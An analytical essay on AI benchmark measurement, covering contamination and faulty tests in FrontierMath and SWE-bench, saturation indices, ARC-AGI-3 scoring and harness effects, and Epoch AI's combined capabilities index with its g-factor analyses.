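OpenAI found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this adds. Readers therefore can't subtract the effect from a published score, and it may differ between models. A model trained on more of the 12 projects could outrank another that is just as good at programming. Contamination can therefore distort the ranking of models as well as their scores, unlike most of the other problems.

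Private problems offer some protection. FrontierMath's are mostly private, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of them. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, Epoch AI also holds back some of the problems themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI holds back. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can access and 55% of the held-back ones. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant. These results are reassuring about cheating, but the two Tier 4 groups had just 28 and 20 problems, so a small advantage could easily have gone undetected.

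### When the test is wrong

Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible because their tests were bad.

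Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution with a different name failed. Other tests checked work that the task description didn't include. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three even though the task described only the third.

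Of the 500 tasks, 82 are faulty, or about 16%. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% had almost reached it. A score of 95% would have been more a reason for suspicion than a sign of greater ability. The slow rise in scores was largely due to faults in the tests, so it was weak evidence that AI was no longer getting much better at programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

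OpenAI recommended that other companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

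These errors can raise scores as well as lower them. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%, but the best one scored 80.3%. Some tests in SWE-bench Pro check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Because the errors work in both directions, no simple correction gives the true figure.

OpenAI sells programming models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But both audits contradict its earlier endorsements, and the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified come from code that anyone can look up.

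FrontierMath had errors as well, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350, according to the final count in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Keeping most problems secret may have made this worse, since it keeps them out of training data but also means that few outsiders can spot a mistake. One of the few public problems had a mistake in the question, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

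Corrections to FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts. This would be expected if the errors affected every model about equally. Estimates of the speed of progress are less reliable, because comparing an old score on the faulty set with a new score on the corrected one counts the repairs as progress. If the highest achievable score could be 84% or 100%, the room left for improvement on the test is also uncertain.

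### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high, and so close together, that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take an expert days or weeks, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in fourteen months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

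The early scores were noisy. Epoch AI recorded 2% for xAI's Grok 4, or one problem out of 48, but eight of its other attempts ran into network or software errors, which Epoch generally had to count as wrong. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the difference as not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%.

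In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, or 40 of the 41 private problems left in Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. By 12 September the model had also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The repairs explain only a small part of this rise from 5% to 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. Even if all 19 had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 8% of the sound problems, which is still far below 97.6%.

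Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is among 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divided it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. Calling the result *R*, their index is

*saturation = e^(−R²)*

If the top five models have the same score, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is much larger than the uncertainty, the index is close to 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

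That "nearly half" depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. The uncertainty is then about 10 points and the index is 0.86, which is high. If all 400 counted, the uncertainty would be about 2 points and the index 0.05, which is low. When they checked the effect of counting every question, the order of the benchmarks was nearly unchanged, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. So their index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

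A study of 60 benchmarks tested some popular remedies for saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, and neither did asking for written answers instead of multiple choice. The result on private questions is weak, because only 4 of the benchmarks were private and the study could have missed a real benefit. But FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and its Tier 4 saturated anyway. Benchmarks written by experts took longer to saturate than others of a similar age.

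Age and size were the best predictors of saturation, which was higher in older and smaller benchmarks. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more questions mean less uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues think that older benchmarks saturate because developers keep optimising their models for the same fixed target, though they acknowledge that they can't establish the cause from their data. They also point out that saturation isn't always bad, since saturating a valid test may mean that AI has mastered the task.

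Burnham goes further, saying that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact. He notes that GPQA lasted about two years, even though models that reason at length before answering arrived in that time and saturated many supposedly hard mathematics tests at once. Adamczewski adds that new benchmarks will cost more as AI improves, but that knowing what AI can do will also be worth more. Both build benchmarks for a living, so one would expect them to be optimistic, but Burnham offers a practical test. If someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a task they care about and it still fails, they can make a new benchmark from that task.

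Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) sets out where to look. The old recipe was a text-only task that is quick to do and easy to grade, and that human experts do better than AI. Designers can keep most of this and drop one part:

- They can add images. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models in which step of the instructions each part first appears. The best models got about 40%.
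- They can make the tasks longer. In MirrorCode, which Adamczewski developed, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation, without seeing the source code. The programs can range from ten lines to millions.
- They can accept answers that are hard to grade, and rely on people who already judge such work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions.
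- They can set problems that no human has solved.

MirrorCode also shows how hard it is to make a benchmark that stays difficult for new models. Adamczewski meant it to be very difficult, but models had saturated many of its early tasks before it was released. They could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an engineer several weeks without AI. They hadn't finished the hardest programs, which run to around 100,000 lines.

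*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked them from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty, an approach that Epoch AI calls "highly subjective". A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

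Once the leading systems all score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer rank them, and the lag between them means little. The benchmark can still show when an achievement happened, such as the month a model first solved nearly all of Tier 4. A harder benchmark makes ranking possible again, but it doesn't show how far the systems are from general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on one set of difficult mathematics problems and 3% on another, and the difference comes entirely from which problems mathematicians chose to include.

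## Do tests of learning new tasks give a better measure?

Developers can prepare a system for any kind of problem they know about in advance, so a high score may reflect the preparation more than the system's general ability. The alternative is to test how quickly a system learns something nobody prepared it for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the best-known case for testing AI this way.

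One of his examples is chess. As with the bar exam, doing well shows more about a person than about a machine, because a person must have learned the game, whereas a program's developers may have written in the knowledge or let it practise for longer than any human life. The OpenAI system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of matches. Chollet says that experimenters can produce as much skill as they like with unlimited data or built-in knowledge. He concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

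### Dividing by preparation

This is why Chollet's definition of intelligence is about efficiency in acquiring skills. Without some weighting terms, his formula is

*intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]*

- Priors are the useful knowledge that the system had before it met the task.
- Experience is the useful information it receives while learning the task.
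- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave the system to work out. If memorising them is enough, the difficulty is zero.

Suppose two systems reach the same level at a new card game with a difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 2. The second has priors of 0.3 and needs experience of 0.9, so its ratio is 0.5. They would tie on a leaderboard, but the first learned this game four times as efficiently.

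Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do for environments, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Even a rough figure for the priors of a language model trained on much of the internet would be guesswork. He designed his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), to hold the preparation constant instead of measuring it. The puzzles require only simple geometry, counting, and what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can touch.

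### Puzzles that people solve in seconds

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public task, each "before" grid has 3 by 3 cells, some coloured and some black, and each "after" grid has 9 by 9. The large grid divides into nine blocks, one for each cell of the small grid. A block is a copy of the whole small grid if its cell is coloured, and entirely black if its cell is black.

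Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025. Language models that answered without first reasoning did badly on ARC-AGI-1, whatever their size. Scores rose sharply in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. This counts in the benchmark's favour, because long reasoning also turned out to matter a great deal in programming and mathematics.

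On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0%, according to a table OpenAI published with the model.

The foundation thinks that some of this rise came from extra practice on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended this. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a new one may no longer require much adaptation. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model had clearly seen ARC material, but the public puzzles alone could account for that, so the example doesn't show how many points came from extra practice.

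### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click the mouse. The player gets no instructions and is not told what counts as winning.

One of the games, tu93, is a kind of maze. A new player has to find out what the keys do, which shapes are walls and where to go to finish the level. The player can learn how the guards and moving patrols behave only by meeting them. Games have several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

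The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to be unlike the 25 public ones. It also ran a million random moves on each game to make sure that players could pass only the easy first level by luck.

A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a visual harness for such games, gives the official formula for one level:

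*level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)*

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the upper-median number among first-time players who finished the level. If five people finished, *h* is the third-best result. A level the system doesn't finish scores zero. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The final score is the average over all games, with each game capped at 100%.

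Suppose people need 20 actions on each of five levels. A system finishes the first level in 20 actions and the next two in 40 each, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 25%, 0% and 0%, and its weighted score for the game is 15%. If it had finished all five levels in 40 actions each, it would have scored 25%.

Actions are a more natural unit than puzzles solved, but squaring the ratio makes the points unequal. A system that goes from four times the human number of actions to twice that number gains 19 points. If it then matches the human number, it gains another 75. The foundation chose the square to penalise systems that try everything, and it had reason to worry about them. In a 2025 preview contest, the winning program scored 12.58% on three hidden games largely by searching for actions that changed the screen.

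The score also covers only part of the denominator of Chollet's fraction. It counts the experience a system gains inside the game, but not what the system learned beforehand or how long it computes between moves.

### Which humans?

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it.

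The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people collectively, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, which makes the baseline harder to match. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated from the play logs that the average tester scored 48% (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but we would expect a figure well under 100% given how the foundation set the baseline.

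The foundation also changed the rule soon after the release. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was at first the second-best of ten players, and a level score couldn't exceed 100%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then led with 0.37%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the April version of the foundation's paper, Opus led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. Which model led matters little when all of them scored below 1%, but the foundation chose what counts as human-level performance on this scale and then revised that choice.

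### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, but scores rose very quickly after that.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as rescored in April) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
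| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. Reading them as improvements on 62.7% would be a mistake, because the choice of harness alone changed Astra's score by 37 points.

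The same list lets us compare two tests of supposedly the same ability, as Regnault compared thermometers. The four leading models from October and November come in the same order on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but the gaps between models are very different on the two tests. Gemini 4 Argon leads a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, by about 10 points on ARC-AGI-2 (91.3% to 81.7%) and by about 95 points on ARC-AGI-3 (97.46% to 2.55%). Claude Haiku 5.5 is 20 points behind Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-2 but slightly ahead of it on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain some of this. Even so, the two tests clearly don't share a scale, and models below the top don't always come in the same order on both.

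GPT-6.2's perfect score also added little information, because its predecessor already had 99.9%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the new model scored 53 on an index of programming ability, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Users complained that it got stuck repeating steps and stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

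In the spring, the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. A person in the same position would have to work out the game again before every move from a list of key presses and a few short notes.

Bigio and Sanders let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next. They also replaced the deletion of old material with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT, so they were not designed for the benchmark.

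ARC Prize now tests models both ways. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it can use the memory features that its developer built. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the 55 private games it uses for commercial models, with Astra set to different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
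|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its own memory features, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with a lot of it. Without them, the amount of reasoning made a huge difference, but more wasn't always better, since Astra did better with none than with a little. This is probably because the Standard harness tests note-taking as well as learning. Astra was unusually good at taking notes and invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving two of the parts in one game.

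The right score depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, because it gives every model the same interface. On that harness, Astra scored eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since the human testers could remember their earlier moves, but its score measures the model and its memory software together.

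Before this, the foundation had firmly opposed harnesses. It wrote in its paper that the official leaderboard would not use one, because a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". It had good evidence for that policy. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the designers built their own understanding of certain games into it. Keeping a model's reasoning is different because it adds no knowledge of any game. The foundation also predicted in the paper that the most general harness ideas would end up inside commercial products.

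Outside claims are harder to assess. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, announced a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using its own harness, while the official score is 30.16%. The foundation has published a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a score means little unless it comes from private games.

### Is it learning that the games measure?

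The testers saw a picture of each game, while the models in the official test received a text version of 4,096 cells. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. The foundation had ruled this out in the spring because Opus could win with the Duke harness while receiving the same text. Those wins show that the text contains enough information to win, but the harness also let the model run code on its past observations, and the code may have handled some of the perception. If the paper is right, some of the scores in the spring were low because the models had trouble seeing the games, whatever their ability to learn.

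AI systems tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected them to need far more exploration than people even when they won. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So most of the variation in scores probably comes from how many levels a system understands, and the squared penalty matters less than its designers intended.

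Astra was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Did the yardstick hold?

In April 2026 Semafor reported that the foundation said the new benchmark would warn when true AGI arrived. Chollet had told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress toward AGI. The best Standard score then rose rapidly, from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months. ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

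This is consistent with Chollet's earlier statement that a rise in scores would mean progress toward AGI, not its arrival. The foundation had also described passing its tests as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Scores below 1% in March were therefore a good reason to think that no model was AGI, at least if the harness was fair. Astra's 99.9% removed that reason but did not show that Astra was AGI.

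It is harder to reconcile with the purpose stated in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. If the score measured that gap, a score of 99.9% would mean that almost no gap remained. The paper does call the gap a moving target. In practice, the foundation writes a new test around whatever AI still can't do, so low first scores can show that a gap exists but not how wide it is.

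Chollet's argument about chess doesn't fully explain why Astra isn't AGI. He allowed an exception for a task that consists of learning new tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be that exception. ARC Prize replies that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. That is fair, because Chollet had asked for a broad range of tasks. But the games were just as narrow in March, when ARC Prize presented them as a test of coping with "unknown unknowns".

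Chollet suggested a better endpoint in December 2024, after o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. He wrote that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't measure how far away AGI is, but others can check whether it has been met by trying to write such tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's contest, still described every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

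The next version may not fit that description. ARC-AGI-3 was still the last entry in ARC Prize's list of results on 20 November 2026, but ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. Most people would find both very hard, so an AI system that failed such a test could still be as capable as the people who tried the games in San Francisco.

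## Can many benchmarks be combined into one scale?

Two benchmarks can show very different gaps between the same two models, as ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 do. A single benchmark also covers only a short stretch of progress. The earliest GPT models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, and recent models all do very well on the common-sense questions researchers used in 2019. Anyone who wants to track AI progress over many years therefore has to combine several benchmarks.

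The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write.

### Comparing students who sat different exams

The index borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty. The theory puts a student's ability and a question's difficulty on the same line, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Chess works in a similar way when puzzles get ratings as well as players. Ho and colleagues replace students with AI models and questions with whole benchmarks:

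*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- *a* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

The slope partly corrects for the uneven steps that Lizka described. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. The same 10-point improvement on the index, from 140 to 150, should raise a model's score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI (from 25% to 72%) but only 20 on WeirdML (from 39% to 59%).

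Nobody can observe *C*, *D* or *a* directly, so a program tries different values until the formula reproduces the known scores as closely as possible. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

### Two models and a missing score

Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. A new model scores 73% on the hard test, and nobody has given it the easy one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both tests have a slope of 0.1. (In practice the program estimates the slopes too, which takes many more models.)

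A score of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so *a(C − D)* is about 1. With a slope of 0.1, the gap between model and test is about 10 points. The old model is 10 points above the easy test and, by the same reasoning, 10 points below the hard one. The new model is 10 points above the hard test. If we put the old model at 130, the easy test is at 120, the hard test at 140 and the new model at 150.

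The new model is 30 points above the easy test, so the formula predicts that it would score about 95% on it. We can make this prediction only because the old model took both tests. If the old model had taken only the easy one, nothing would connect the two tests and we couldn't compare the models.

We put the old model at 130 arbitrarily. Subtracting 100 from every capability and difficulty leaves all the gaps the same, and so all the predictions. Doubling every number doubles the gaps, but halving the slopes cancels this out. In general, for any positive *k* and any *s*,

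*(a/k) × [(kC + s) − (kD + s)] = a(C − D)*

| | Original numbers | Subtract 100 | Then double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| Old model | 130 | 30 | 60 |
| Hard test | 140 | 40 | 80 |
| New model | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Slope of both tests | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| New model's predicted score on the easy test | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| New model's number compared with the old one's | 15% higher | 67% higher | 67% higher |

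Epoch AI's combined scale is at best an interval scale in Stevens's terms. Epoch AI fixes its zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A score that is a third higher on a combined scale doesn't mean a model is a third more intelligent, because the percentage depends on where the scale puts its zero. GPT-4 scores 125.8 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167, about a third more. Ho and colleagues used a different zero and unit, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 on their scale but 19% above it on the published index.

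### How fast the index has risen

Gains in score can be compared even though the scores can't be read as amounts. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher, a rise of about 10 points a year. Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher than it, a rise of nearly 16 points a year.

Ho and colleagues found that progress among the leading models almost doubled in speed around April 2024. Their evidence was fairly weak, because the same procedure detected a speed-up 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that contained none. Later models have made the finding more convincing. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, estimates the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, 90% faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch AI still measured about 14 points a year.

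The estimated speed of progress doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the calculation a hundred times, the yearly gain was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units on their scale, around a central estimate of 0.55. But their data doesn't cover kinds of tasks that have no benchmark.

Comparing speeds also requires equal steps along the scale. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This holds in the formula, where, with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 10 points always multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. But it follows from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose. They also tried a straight line from 0% to 100%, which fitted the scores about as well. Going from 80% to 90% takes twice as large an increase in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the S-shaped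 curve, but the same increase on the straight line. The equal steps are therefore partly an assumption, although using many benchmarks of different difficulty probably reduces the problem, since few models are near the top of all of them at once.

The assumption matters less for measuring how far apart models are in time. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the paper's scale. At a rate of 0.55 units a year, the leading companies were less than five months apart.

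### One number or several?

A single capability number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers can check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination, called the first principal component, would explain 100% of the variation across five benchmarks if one number determined each model's scores on all of them, and about 20% if the scores were completely unrelated.

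*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Larger samples give lower but still high figures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports 66% for 591 models, using a related method, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In people, the g factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

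Analyses agree much less about the second component. In Krakauer's data, it explained 7% of the variation and separated models relatively good at school arithmetic and short programs from those relatively good at competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a different second component, which he calls "Claudiness", in nearly the same data that Ho and colleagues used. Models that score high on it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, like many of Anthropic's Claude models. Krakauer couldn't have found this pattern because his five benchmarks included no test of vision.

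Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index even if it is very capable in its own field, and publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

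Krakauer thinks the general factor is breaking up as models specialise. Across four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. The analysis of 156 models, published a month before his, still found only one factor.

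### Ability or training effort?

Suppose we gave children aged 5 to 15 a spelling test, timed them over 100 metres and measured their feet. The results would be strongly correlated, even though foot size doesn't affect spelling. A single component would explain most of the variation, and it would mostly reflect age.

Release date could play the same role for AI models, because later models are better than early ones at nearly everything. Krakauer tested this by subtracting from each model's score the score expected for its release date. The first component still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Release date alone therefore doesn't explain the general factor.

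The correlation between benchmark scores could still come from differences in training effort, since even two models released in the same week may differ enormously in the computing power used to train them. Most developers also train on similar text and know which benchmarks their customers will look at.

The benchmarks also have a lot in common. Ilić and Gignac suspect that their 66% is somewhat inflated because the tests were so similar. They did not call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because they would expect true AGI to show up across both verbal and spatial tests. Ho and colleagues say their selection of benchmarks probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

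The index held up fairly well when one narrow version of this objection was tested. If companies were mainly training for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on unreported ones. Ho and colleagues compared nine advertised benchmarks with ten others and found a difference of 0.12 units, or less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference as large. The test was small, and it couldn't detect effort that improves performance on both groups, such as buying better mathematics problems for training.

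Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a common "mental energy". Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without it if each test draws on many small skills and tests share some of them. As Krakauer points out, the g factor can be a real statistical pattern even if no single mental capacity causes it.

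The cause of the correlations between benchmark scores hardly matters for ranking models, since a summary of many scores is useful either way, but it matters a great deal for judging progress toward AGI. If one underlying ability produces all the scores, a high index value is evidence that a model will cope with tasks nobody has tested. The value mainly reflects the kinds of tasks developers have been working on if the scores come from training effort instead. I don't think the correlations can settle this, because we would expect them under both explanations. A better test would be how well the index predicts performance on tasks that no developer had thought to prepare for.

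### Why there is no mark for AGI

The index has no maximum, and its two fixed points are AI models. One could try to add a human level by giving people the same benchmarks, but their results might not match any single level on the scale. People without special training outscored the leading models on SimpleBench, a text benchmark in the original study, when it came out, but most people would score zero on FrontierMath.

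Suppose two benchmarks are equally hard for AI models, with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, and a person scores 95% on one and 2% on the other. The first result puts the person at 174 on the scale and the second at 106. The average, 140, would not describe the person's ability on either benchmark. The formula works for AI models because the same benchmarks are hard for most of them, and there is no reason to expect the same ones to be hard for people.

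The hardest benchmark on the list wouldn't be a good threshold for AGI either. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. Epoch AI also includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a system that got nearly everything right on all 41 benchmarks would have no index value until someone wrote harder tests.

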